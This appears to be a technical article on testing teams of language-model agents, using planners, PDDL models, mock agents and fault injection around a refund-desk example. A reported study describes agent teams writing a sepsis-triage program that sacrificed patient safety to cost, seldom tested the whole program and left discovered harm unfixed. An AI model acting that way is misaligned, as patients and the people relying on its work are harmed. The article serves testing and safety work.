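# Testing teams of language-model agents with planner-generated workflows and injected mock agents

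## What is tested, and why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Some software divides a task among several language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as calling a tool or sending a message. A team of agents can work well for weeks and then fail because an approval came late, a message went missing or one agent confidently gave a wrong answer. Testers can look for these failures before they reach users by combining two older techniques. First, a planning algorithm works out the sequences of steps the team could take to reach the system's goals. The tester then replaces chosen agents with stand-ins that deliberately cause these problems.

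### Agents, handoffs and traces

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a three-step loop. The model plans how to make progress, the software around it carries out an action, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next plan. Unlike a chatbot answering a single question, an agent can therefore change course partway through a task.

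An agent team is a group of agents working on one task, which the research literature calls a multi-agent system. The orchestrator, which may be ordinary code or an agent, decides which agent acts next and what it receives. In a handoff, one agent passes work, data or control to another. For example, in OpenAI's *Quickstart* for developers, a router hands off requests to specialist agents. A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and other actions in one run, and it is the tester's main evidence. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has built-in tracing.

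Suppose a retailer uses four agents to handle refunds. An intake agent reads the customer's message, a records agent looks up the order, an approval agent decides whether company policy allows the refund, and a payment agent sends the money. This route from request to goal is a workflow. When nothing goes wrong, the trace has three handoffs and one payment.

### Why the same request takes different routes

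A language model samples its text from a range of likely continuations, so two identical requests can get different replies. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated queries can produce inconsistent outputs even at a temperature of zero. It adds that outputs also vary with the choice of model, its settings and the wording of the prompt, where a subtle change can reverse an answer. The paper treats any change to the model, the settings or an agent's prompt as creating a new system to test.

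In a team, these differences compound. The intake agent might summarise a message as "customer wants money back for a lamp" on one run and "customer reports a broken lamp" on the next, and the second summary could lead the records agent to open a repair case. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this path dependence, where an early misunderstanding can lock the team into a course that is increasingly hard to recover from.

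Timing can also change the order of a team's steps, even if every agent would have given the same replies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) released magelab, an orchestration program in which every agent has a queue of incoming tasks and messages. In one of its two modes, all the agents run at the same time. If a message arrives a moment later, its recipient may already be working on something else.

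One successful run is therefore weak evidence, and a small batch of successful runs is not much better for rare events. An event that occurs in one run out of a thousand will be absent from a batch of thirty about 97% of the time. A tester can cause the event deliberately in every run, but still has to repeat the test because the team's response to the event also varies.

### The tester's vocabulary

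A planner is a search algorithm, not a language model. It finds actions that lead from a start state to a goal, using a formal description of what each action requires and changes. In ordinary software testing, a mock replaces a real component that the tester would rather not run, such as a payment service. A mock agent replaces one member of the team, follows the tester's instructions and may check what it receives.

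A fault is a disturbance that the tester introduces. A failure occurs when the system under test behaves wrongly, whether or not anyone injected a fault. Suppose the tester delays the refund approval by ten minutes, and the orchestrator stops waiting and requests approval again. Both approvals then arrive, and the payment agent pays twice. The delay is the fault, and the second payment is the failure. If the team handles the delay and pays only once, no failure has occurred.

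An oracle is whatever determines whether a run was correct, such as a rule in code, a human reader or another language model. Coverage is the share of items on a stated list, such as agents or handoffs, that the tests have exercised. Full coverage of the refund team's three handoffs means only that each occurred in some test, so any of them could still fail if delayed.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

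In the double payment, the approval agent approved a valid refund and the payment agent paid on a valid approval. Both agents would pass separate tests. Reid and colleagues make the general point in their 2025 report: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One mechanism they describe is the cascade, in which an agent makes an unpredictable error, the next agent typically accepts the flawed output as valid, and each further step enlarges the mistake.

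In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 modes, a scheme they call MAST. They based the scheme on a close reading of 150 traces with expert human annotators. According to the paper's conference abstract, the annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

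The 14 modes fall into three groups. System design issues make up 44.2% of the failures and include agents departing from the task specification or repeating finished steps. Another 32.3% are inter-agent misalignment, such as when one agent withholds information another needs or ignores what another reported. The remaining 23.5% are task verification failures, in which the run stops too early or a check accepts a wrong result.

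Nearly a third of the failures, then, arose in exchanges between agents, which a test of a single agent does not include. The percentages are shares of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found and do not measure how often teams fail. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, well behind those of late 2026, so the proportions may have shifted. More important for rare failures, the traces include a lost message or a late approval only if one happened to occur on its own.

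*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later paper, has a similar gap. It allows several labels for each failure because causes often interact, but it concentrates on multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer. It mostly leaves out near misses that a tester would want to know about, where communication went wrong but the team still reached the right result.

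### When every agent does its own part

A team can also fail when nothing disturbs it. Srinivasan and colleagues used two programming tasks from *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues had found that teams behaved less safely than single agents. In the first task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which brings the average to $1,445 even if no one else is treated. The agents therefore had to favor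 either catching sepsis or limiting cost, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

In one set-up, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project-manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. Each combination of set-up and model ran about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

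The models ranked differently on the second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer can't infer how a team of agents will behave from testing a single agent that uses the same model, and a good team result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

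Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for bystanders each leaving it to the others to help. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than single agents did, discovered the harm to patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix once they had discovered it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. It fell to about 4 after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it.

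That is good evidence for the sepsis task but weaker evidence beyond it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The annotator was a language model that was given each run's outcome before it labelled the transcripts, although it had to support each label with a quotation. All five models came from Anthropic.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. In the most dependable arrangement, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coding agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. Even this closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on the recommender, leaving the team 8 points behind.

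The sepsis result shows the value of testing the whole team. A coding agent could deliver a sound module that passed any test of that module, while no agent ran the assembled program. This gap appeared in ordinary runs, so finding it does not require a mock agent. A team whose members treat the overall result as outside their assignment may well also handle a late or contradictory message badly. Injected faults are useful for testing this, because ordinary runs seldom do.

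Some deployments offer few opportunities for such failures. After consulting companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues reported that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare outside coding tools. Customer-facing systems with several agents often ran only one at a time, and each handoff passed on the full original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Such a team needs fewer of these tests than one whose agents work in parallel and see only part of the task.

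### What developers test at present

Developers mostly test the predictable parts of these systems. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly 127,000 test functions from 39 open-source frameworks and 439 applications that use them. They sorted samples of 377 and 382 test functions by hand, according to the part of the system each one exercised. By their summary, over 70% of the testing effort goes to tools and workflows, and under 5% goes to the part in which the model reasons and chooses actions. Prompts appear in about 1% of tests.

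The first of those figures is imprecise. In the detailed breakdown, four kinds of component, including tools and workflows, account for 65% of the tests in frameworks and 75.6% in applications, so tools and workflows alone cannot reach 70% in frameworks. The imbalance is clear without that figure. The study covers only unit tests, which check small pieces of code, in public Python projects as of mid-2025. Private companies, and teams that test the whole system by hand, may do better.

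Developers have a sensible reason for these priorities. A faulty tool tends to fail the same way each time, so a test can catch it, whereas a model's reply may differ on every run and still be acceptable. But these priorities leave prompts unprotected when a provider updates a model, and Hasan and colleagues found that developers seldom test groups of collaborating agents. Between a fifth and a quarter of the sampled tests do use a mock or something similar, for example to imitate a call to an outside service. A mock agent applies the same technique to a member of the team.

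### The method in outline

Planning-based test generation, mock agents and fault injection each have their own literature, but success with one does not show that the combination works. Combined, they form a five-step cycle. The tester describes the agents, what each needs before it can act, what its actions change, and the team's goals. A planner turns that description into workflows, including some the tester might not have thought of. At a chosen point in a workflow, the tester replaces a real agent with a mock one and injects a fault, such as an approval that arrives after the deadline. An oracle judges the trace and the final result. The tester then repeats the run, since the team may respond differently the next time, and moves on to another fault or workflow.

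## Describing the agents and their goals for a planner

A planner can only search a formal description, which can be short for a team of agents. It lists the facts that matter to the team's work, which of them hold at the start, which should hold at the end, and the actions that make them true or false. These make up a classical planning problem.

### The refund desk

The examples from here on use a refund desk with six agents, a larger version of the earlier refund team. The policy agent does the job of the earlier approval agent. The two new agents are fraud check, which clears the customer, and notice, which writes to the customer after a payment or a refusal. Payment now needs a clearance as well as an approval.

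| Agent | Action | Facts it needs | Facts it makes true | Facts it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | open-case | request-waiting | case-open | request-waiting |
| Records | find-order | case-open | order-found | |
| Policy | approve | order-found, undecided | approved | undecided |
| Policy | refuse | order-found, undecided | refused | undecided |
| Fraud check | clear | order-found | cleared | |
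| Payment | pay | approved, cleared, unpaid | paid | unpaid |
| Notice | notify-paid | paid | customer-told | |
| Notice | notify-refused | refused | customer-told | |

At the start, three facts hold: request-waiting, undecided and unpaid.

The facts an action needs are its preconditions, and the changes it makes are its effects. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. In the standard definition, which Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, also use, an action *a* can happen in state *s* only if *s* contains all of its preconditions. The next state is then

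*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

An action changes a state by removing the facts it makes false, then adding the ones it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action can happen when its turn comes and the last state contains every goal fact.

Suppose a case has reached the state {case-open, order-found, approved, cleared, unpaid}. The pay action can be applied because this state contains its three preconditions. The action removes unpaid and adds paid. No action restores unpaid, so no plan can pay the same case twice.

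Most planners read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file holds the general rules, and a problem file holds one particular case. This fragment of the domain file defines two of the eight actions:

```
(:action approve
  :parameters (?c - case)
  :precondition (and (order-found ?c) (undecided ?c))
  :effect (and (approved ?c) (not (undecided ?c))))

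(:action pay
  :parameters (?c - case)
  :precondition (and (approved ?c) (cleared ?c) (unpaid ?c))
  :effect (and (paid ?c) (not (unpaid ?c))))
```

The symbol ?c stands for any case. The problem file names an actual one and gives its start state and goal:

```
(:objects r1 - case)
(:init (request-waiting r1) (undecided r1) (unpaid r1))
(:goal (and (paid r1) (customer-told r1)))
```

### Why policy has two actions

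A classical action always has the same effects, but the policy agent can either approve or refuse. The model therefore has one action for approving and another for refusing, and the fact "undecided" prevents a plan from using both. The notice agent also has two actions, because its letter can follow either a payment or a refusal.

If the goal were only customer-told, the planner could reach it in four actions by having the policy agent refuse, whereas the route through payment takes six. A planner that prefers short plans would therefore never produce a workflow that includes a payment. The tester should write two goals, one requiring paid and customer-told and the other requiring refused and customer-told, and run the planner on each.

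This would be an odd way to run a real refund desk, since the orchestrator shouldn't decide that the policy agent will approve. But a tester can get an approval by submitting an order that plainly qualifies or by replacing the policy agent with a mock agent that approves.

### Random errors and free choices

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, encountered a harder version of this problem. They want a planner to orchestrate a live system, with each action in the plan representing a call to a language-model agent. They study running agents rather than testing them, but a tester has to model the same uncertainty.

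An agent's behavior can be unpredictable for two reasons. It may make a random error, such as reporting a booking that doesn't exist. It may also choose freely among several acceptable ways of doing its job, each with different consequences for later agents.

Some planners solve fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) problems, in which actions have uncertain results. *FONDANT* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an action has one precondition and a set of possible effects. Each time the action happens, one of those effects occurs, and the planner does not control which.

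*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) lists three grades of solution. A weak solution may reach the goal but is not guaranteed to. A strong solution reaches it whatever happens. A strong cyclic solution is guaranteed to reach it as long as every possible effect eventually occurs, so it suits a booking tool that sometimes times out but works on a later try.

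This scheme is poorly suited to representing an agent's free choices. For example, a travel agent program might be able to book a morning or an evening flight, where only the morning flight arrives before the hotel desk closes. A strong solution must work with either flight, so if nothing can make up for a late arrival, the planner finds no strong solution. A weak solution can use the morning flight, but only by treating it as a lucky outcome. An agent that knows about the hotel would choose the morning flight on purpose, which a list of possible effects cannot express. Planning researchers call this angelic non-determinism, meaning that the outcome is open but the agent can settle it in the plan's favour. Daneshi and colleagues conclude that FOND planners cannot capture it directly.

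The refund desk's two policy actions avoid the difficulty by letting the planner pick the outcome. The table leaves out random errors, such as a lost message or an approval that policy invented, because the tester will introduce them later as faults. The planner only has to work out how the desk should run when its agents do their jobs.

### Two kinds of failure in a travel planner

Daneshi and colleagues built a small travel system to test their approach. The classical planner Fast Downward outlined a trip, and a single booking agent, running on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, made every booking. The agent also had the traveller's budget, which was not in the planning model. After each booking, a monitoring module checked the result.

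The failures fall into two types. In a Type I failure, the agent books nothing of the requested kind, perhaps because it invented a booking or reached its token limit while reasoning. Retrying usually fixes this. In a Type II failure, the agent completes a booking that breaks the plan. It may have booked a different item from the one specified, or the times may conflict, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in.

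How the system recovers from a Type II failure depends on what went wrong. If the agent booked a different item, the system keeps that booking, adds it to the problem file and plans the rest of the trip around it. If the times clash, it cancels the latest booking, keeps the earlier ones and plans again. Another language-model agent updates the problem file, which could introduce another error. The system can't yet handle a trip for which every alternative exceeds the budget. Daneshi and colleagues present the case study to show that the design can work, but they don't report success rates.

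Type II failures matter more to a tester because no agent reports a problem. At the refund desk, the payment agent might issue store credit when the policy agent had approved a refund to the customer's card. The payment agent would record a success, the notice agent would send its letter, and a test that checked only for error messages would pass.

### How much detail to include

The budget in the travel system shows how the wrong level of detail causes trouble. The agent based its choices on information the planner didn't have, and Daneshi and colleagues identify this mismatch as a main cause of bookings that contradicted the plan. But they also point out that including every airline, departure time and layover in the model would produce a very large planning problem.

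The refund desk has ten yes-or-no facts, which allow at most 1,024 combinations for a single case, most of them unreachable. Each additional fact doubles that maximum. A workable rule is to include a fact if it changes which agent may act next or what that agent may do. The wording of the customer's complaint doesn't affect either, so it can stay inside intake. If refunds above $500 require a manager's signature, the model must include a fact for the signature but not the exact amount. If the desk offers store credit as well as card refunds, "approved" has to become two facts.

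The number of actions the model needs also depends on which faults the tester plans to inject. The policy agent may consult several documents before it answers, and one action can cover the whole process. But if the payment agent first reserves the money and then sends it, and the tester wants to delay a message between those steps, the model needs a separate action for each.

Any model leaves something out. For example, the table has no action for a fraud check that flags a customer, so no workflow derived from it will include one. Finding such omissions takes separate work.

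### Where the model comes from

The model has only eight actions, so a person who knows the refund rules can write it by hand and reuse it across many tests. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes this approach in video-game testing, where an expert writes the domain file once and changes it only when the game changes substantially. The game supplies the start state, so each new test needs only a new goal. The refund desk could likewise take its start states from the case database.

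Balyo and colleagues had six language models translate goals from plain English into PDDL. Of the 90 examples, 45 were goals that the domain could not express, which the models should have refused. The models got 92% to 96% of the examples right, but each wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the impossible requests. This is the error that matters most to a tester. For example, the refund desk's planning model has no clock, so it cannot express "the customer gets the money within a day". If a translation dropped the deadline without warning, the resulting test would be valid but would not check whether the money arrived on time.

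Another source is the material developers already have, which usually includes each agent or tool's name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that this material explains how to call a tool but not when to call it. They had language models infer the missing preconditions and effects from documentation and traces, then used the results to decide which tools an agent could see at each step. Agents completed 98% of 102 tasks with the inferred descriptions and 99% with correct ones.

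That is encouraging, though the 100 tools were synthetic, the experiment supplied the vocabulary of facts in advance, and the traces came mainly from successful runs. Comparing the state before and after a successful call shows the call's effects. It does not show which of the many facts that held beforehand were necessary, so failed calls are better evidence for preconditions.

Program code is also a useful source, but taking the rules under test from it is risky. If the orchestrator's code omits the fraud clearance requirement, a model copied from that code will omit it too, and tests based on the model won't catch the bug. The preconditions for the pay action should therefore come from the company's refund policy. The code can supply less disputed details, such as which agent receives a case first.

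### How reliable drafted models are

A language model can also draft the planning model from a written description, but older results were poor. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites the Planetarium benchmark, on which over 96% of drafts were valid PDDL but only 25% to 34% had the intended meaning.

Recent models have largely solved the easier half of the job, writing a problem file when a correct domain file already exists. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on classical problems, where a program could check whether a draft meant the same as the reference file. Between 93% and 100% of the drafts did. On problems that also involved time or numbers, a planner could solve nearly all the drafts, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Some of the others may be correct,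 since a correct file can differ from the reference, but a draft being solvable is still weak evidence that it is right.

Another planning system was also weak on timetables. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a team of agents to draft and repair PDDL. With GPT-5.4, the team solved 90% to 100% of the problems in four sets of long planning tasks, compared with 7% to 49% for the same model planning alone. On scheduling meetings and trips, the team was not clearly better than the model alone. A tester checking a ten-minute approval deadline may do better to put it in the test than in the planning model.

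The domain file is harder to draft because it contains the rules. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026) had nine language models draft about 100 domains by three methods, with up to three rounds of syntax correction. They compared each draft with a reference using F1, a score that falls when the draft omits an item or adds a wrong one. Preconditions averaged 57% to 64%, depending on the method, and effects 61% to 70%. They think preconditions probably scored lower because people usually state what an action does but not its conditions. The language models date from 2025 or earlier. The score also penalises sound drafts that differ from the reference, so the gap between preconditions and effects is more informative than the absolute figures.

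Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) used a better test in *PDDLCoder* by running the resulting plans. Their agent drafts both files from a plain description, decides when to call a syntax checker and a planner, and revises its work. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it produced a working plan for 89.6% of 106 problems, while the best of the earlier drafting methods they adapted reached 45.3%. Success depended heavily on the language model, falling to 53% with gpt-oss-120b and zero with Llama 4 Scout. On nine of the 11 problems where DeepSeek failed, a planner could solve the drafts, but the resulting plans did not work.

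Asking a language model to check the draft can help or hurt, depending on what the model reads. When Tantakoun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the PDDL for each action, the precondition score fell from 66% to 55%, because Gemini often recommended removing conditions that were needed. Laule and colleagues' reviewer saw the task description and the finished plan but not the PDDL, and removing that reviewer cut the success rate by about 21 percentage points. The two experiments used different language models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but reviewing plans seems more useful than reviewing PDDL. A refund issued without a fraud check is easier to notice in a plan than a missing word is in a definition.

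A draft may misrepresent the task even after a critic approves it. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven drafts that misrepresented the task and rejected eight of the 17 that were faithful. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, as the critic, and a stronger model might do better.

### What a missing precondition does

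Suppose the draft omits `cleared` from the preconditions for `pay` because the language model never received the document containing the fraud rule. The file is still valid, and the planner returns a five-step workflow: `open-case`, `find-order`, `approve`, `pay`, `notify-paid`. When the tester runs it on the real desk, the payment agent receives an approval without a clearance and correctly declines to send the money. Because the expected result was a payment, the test reports that the payment agent failed, although the error is in the planning model.

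A developer who trusts the report might loosen the payment agent's instructions until the test passes. Or the payment agent might already send the money without a clearance, so the test passes straight away and hides a real failure.

The planner's output would not reveal the missing precondition. Removing a precondition leaves existing plans valid and can only allow more, so the planner still succeeds, and replaying successful traces does not expose the mistake. A missing effect is often easier to spot. If approve did not make approved true, the planner would find no plan for a payment. An unnecessary precondition is harder to notice, but it can rule out valid workflows. If the model wrongly required an approval before the fraud check, the planner would never produce a workflow in which the fraud check finishes first.

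Oswald and colleagues measure such errors by calculating what share of the correct model's plans work in the draft, and what share of the draft's plans work in the correct model. In the refund desk example, suppose we count only plans that result in a payment and a letter and never repeat an action. The correct model has two, since approve and clear can come in either order. Both work in the faulty draft, so the first score is 100%. The draft has five such plans, because clear can go in any of four places after find-order or be left out. Only two of the five work in the correct model, so the second score is 40%. This low second score shows that the draft is too permissive.

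A tester rarely has a correct model to compare against, but can write a few plans that must work and a few that must fail at a particular step. For example, the sequence open-case, find-order, approve, pay should fail at pay. The table contains 12 preconditions, and for each one the tester can write a short plan in which only that precondition is unmet when the action is attempted. These 12 plans would detect the removal of any single precondition, and a program can run them whenever someone edits the model.

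Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used plans of both kinds to study repairs. They asked language models to repair 12 domains in which earlier researchers had added or removed preconditions and effects at random. The best model, GLM 5.2, made repairs that closely matched the introduced errors, with an F1 of 0.87, but its repaired domains passed only 82% of the test plans on average. The highest pass rate for any language model that could see the test plans was 92%. A conventional search algorithm passes them all by design, but its F1 was only 0.49 because it looks for the smallest change that satisfies the tests and ignores what the names mean.

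A model can therefore pass every test plan and still contain the wrong rule, especially when there are few plans. For the refund desk, a language model can suggest the repair and a program can run the test plans, but someone who knows the refund policy should read the changed preconditions before the planner uses them.

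## Generating test workflows with a planner

Once the refund desk has a checked planning model, the tester no longer has to write workflows by hand.

### Searching the refund desk

The simplest way for a planner to find a workflow is breadth-first search. It lists every state that one action can produce from the start, then every state that two actions can produce, and so on. At the refund desk, a full search finds only 12 states:

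| Actions taken | States that appear for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start |
| 1 | Case open |
| 2 | Order found |
| 3 | Approved; refused; cleared |
| 4 | Approved and cleared; refused and cleared; refused and customer told |
| 5 | Paid; refused, cleared and customer told |
| 6 | Paid and customer told |

The goal "refused and customer told" first holds after four actions, and only one sequence is that short: open-case, find-order, refuse, notify-refused. "Paid and customer told" takes six actions. Two sequences of that length reach it, because policy and fraud check can work in either order:

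```
open-case, find-order, approve, clear, pay, notify-paid
open-case, find-order, clear, approve, pay, notify-paid
```

Both sequences pass through the state in which policy has approved the refund and fraud check has cleared the customer. Many search programs save memory by storing only one route to each state, so they would return one of these workflows and drop the other. The tester needs both because the payment agent must wait for both decisions, whichever comes first, and it could handle one order correctly but fail the other.

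Larger models need a more efficient search. *Rapid goal-oriented automated software testing using MEA-graph planning* (Gupta, Fu and colleagues, 2007) used a planning graph, which alternates layers of facts with layers of actions that those facts allow. For the refund desk, the third layer of actions contains approve, refuse and clear. The graph marks approve and refuse as mutually exclusive because of the fact "undecided". Approve and clear don't interfere, so a plan can use both in the same layer.

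After the fourth layer, "paid" and "customer told" are each possible, but not together, because the only letter available by then is a refusal. The fifth layer adds notify-paid, which makes the two facts compatible, and the planner then works backward from the goal to select the plan's actions. The resulting plan is a partial order of six actions in five layers, which leaves the order of approve and clear open. Gupta and colleagues' version first traces backward from the goal to find which actions could contribute to it. In a robot simulation, this was more efficient than building the graph without regard to the goal.

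### Where the idea came from

Planners have generated software tests since the 1990s. Most test generators of the time followed a procedure for building command sequences. In *Test sequences as plans*, Howe, von Mayrhauser and Mraz instead described how the commands interact and had a planner infer the sequences. They then applied this approach to the command language of StorageTek's robot tape library, which stores tapes and moves them to a drive for reading. In 1997 they compared their planner with a conventional generator on that system and concluded that the two were complementary.

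The tape library also showed the limits of planners. Colorado State University's *Benchmark Planning Problems from Storage Technology Software Test Generation Domain* describes a planning model with 11 actions and 25 predicates, or kinds of fact. The model is not much larger than the refund desk's, but its problems were remarkably difficult for planners. The researchers tried six planners on more than 200 problems, some of them from the tape library. No planner solved them all, and each was the fastest on at least one. Switching among the six until one succeeded solved more problems than any single planner but took more computing time. Planners have improved since then, but a search that runs out of time still doesn't prove that a workflow is impossible.

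Other researchers changed what the tester supplies. Scheetz, von Mayrhauser and France derived test objectives from UML design diagrams and translated them into planning problems. In *Using a Goal-driven Approach to Generate Test Cases for GUIs* (1999), Memon, Pollack and Soffa tested programs with windows and menus, including Microsoft's WordPad. They argued that a tester usually has a good idea of what users want to achieve, and that stating those goals is easier than writing out every sequence of clicks.

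One of their examples is structured like the refund desk. To make a drawing, the user loads a file, merges in two others and saves the result. The merges can happen in either order, so one partial-order plan gives two tests. Memon and colleagues also planned in two stages. The planner first produced broad steps such as "load file", then expanded them into clicks. A user can reach the same folder by pressing Home or by pressing Up twice, so one broad plan produced several detailed tests with little extra work. At the refund desk, find-order could similarly expand into a search by order number or by email address.

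These methods rely on predictable software. Gupta and colleagues assume that each action has one known result and that nothing happens outside the tester's control. That is reasonable for a menu button, but a language-model agent may not do what the tester expects. For a team of agents, the planner's workflow describes one correct way to handle a request, and the tester checks whether the team follows it.

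### Getting many tests from one model

The easiest way to get another test is to change the start state. Suppose a customer requests a refund for an order that the desk has already refunded. The start state then contains "paid" instead of "unpaid". If the goal is "refused and customer told", the planner returns the usual four steps. If the goal is "paid and customer told", it returns only one step, notify-paid, because the model doesn't require an open case before the notice agent writes. The tester has to decide whether the real desk may send a letter without an open case and, if not, add that precondition to the model.

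The tester can also ask for several plans with the same start and goal. The K* planner, which Kang (2025) used to grade language models in *Scaling LLM Planning*, returns a set of the best plans. For a refund that ends in payment, the first two plans are the six-step workflows. Every longer plan repeats an action, such as looking up the same order twice. One or two of these may be worth running, since agents do repeat actions, but dozens would add little. Asking for more plans is most useful when the planning model contains distinct ways to reach the goal.

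To require a particular order or handoff, the tester can add a marker fact to the model. For example, to require clearance before approval, the tester adds a copy of the approve action that also needs "cleared" and makes a new fact, "cleared-first", true. Adding "cleared-first" to the goal forces the planner to use the copy. A handoff can be required in the same way, with the action that receives the work making the marker true.

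The tester can also give the planner a forbidden state as a goal, such as a case that is both refused and paid. If the planner searches all 12 states and finds no plan, the model's rules prevent that state, but the agents may still break those rules. If it finds a plan, either the company's rules have a gap or the model is missing a precondition.

To test the agents, the tester can aim for a state just short of the forbidden one. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing close to forbidden states to see whether the next step enters one. At the refund desk, the steps open-case, find-order and approve lead to a case with an approval but no clearance. The tester then passes the approval to the payment agent and checks that the agent doesn't send the money.

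The payment agent also needs a test in which only the approval is missing, just as the short plans check the planning model one precondition at a time. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat analyse coverage conditions for this kind of testing in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*. They needed only a planner to test flight rules in planning models for uses such as space missions.

### Why not test every route?

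The refund desk has so few routes that a tester could run them all, but this soon becomes impossible as a system grows. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the routes through belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These are an older kind of program that pursues goals by choosing from a library of plans written by a programmer. Each plan may set further goals, which have their own plans, so the choices form a tree.

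Suppose every goal has *j* plans, every plan above the lowest level sets *k* further goals, and there are *d* levels of goals. If every action succeeds, the number of routes is

*j*^((*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1))

With two plans per goal, two further goals per plan and three levels, the top-level goal can succeed in 2⁷, or 128, ways. The number grows much faster if the agent can try its other plan after a failure. If each of a goal's two plans can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, the goal can succeed in 2*s* + 2*fs* ways. The second term counts the routes in which one plan fails and the other then works, and these routes also increase the count at the next level up.

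| Levels of goals | Successful routes if no action fails | Successful routes with a second plan to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | About 6.33 trillion |

The three-level tree has only 62 actions, but testing all its successful routes at one per second would take about 200,000 years. Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business process at the carmaker Daimler, with 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful routes without second attempts and nearly a trillion with them, even if each plan at the bottom of the tree had just one action.

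Language-model agents don't usually choose from a fixed library, so these totals don't apply to them directly. But an orchestrator that tries another agent or tool after a failed step multiplies its routes in the same way. If it can repeat the same step without limit, the number of routes is infinite.

Testers can reduce the number of routes in two ways. One is to limit the number of failed actions in a run. The two-level tree has 2,946 routes, counting unsuccessful ones, but only 80 of them contain at most one failed action, which is a good reason to start with one fault per run.

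The other way is to cover the connections between steps instead of whole routes. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that 141 tests could cover every connection in the three-level tree. Winikoff describes this as a minimum standard and notes arguments for covering whole paths when a system's behavior depends on its history. Language-model agents fit that description well because earlier messages stay in their context. For example, a payment agent might handle an approval correctly in a short case but mishandle the same approval after a long dispute.

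### Planning until every item is covered

A coverage list for the refund desk could contain its eight actions, its seven handoffs, and the two possible orders of approval and clearance, 17 items in all. A handoff here means one agent produces a fact that another needs. Intake passes work to records, which passes it to policy and fraud check. Both pass their results to payment, and payment reports to notice. Policy also reports refusals directly to notice.

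This loop plans and runs tests until it has dealt with every item:

```
uncovered = all items on the coverage list

for each item on the coverage list:
    if item is not in uncovered:
        continue

    plan = shortest plan that includes item
           and ends with the customer paid and told,
           or refused and told
    if no plan exists:
        report "impossible in this model"
        continue
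    if the planner ran out of time:
        report "no plan found yet"
        continue

    repeat up to 5 times:
        write a request and starting data for plan
        run the team and record the trace
        remove every item seen in the trace from uncovered
        if item is not in uncovered:
            stop repeating

    if item is still in uncovered:
        report "planned but never observed"
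```

If the team follows each plan, the refund desk needs only three workflows. The planner starts with open-case and picks the short refusal, which covers seven items. The next uncovered item is approve, which requires a payment workflow, and that workflow covers nine more items. The third workflow covers the last item, the other order of approval and clearance.

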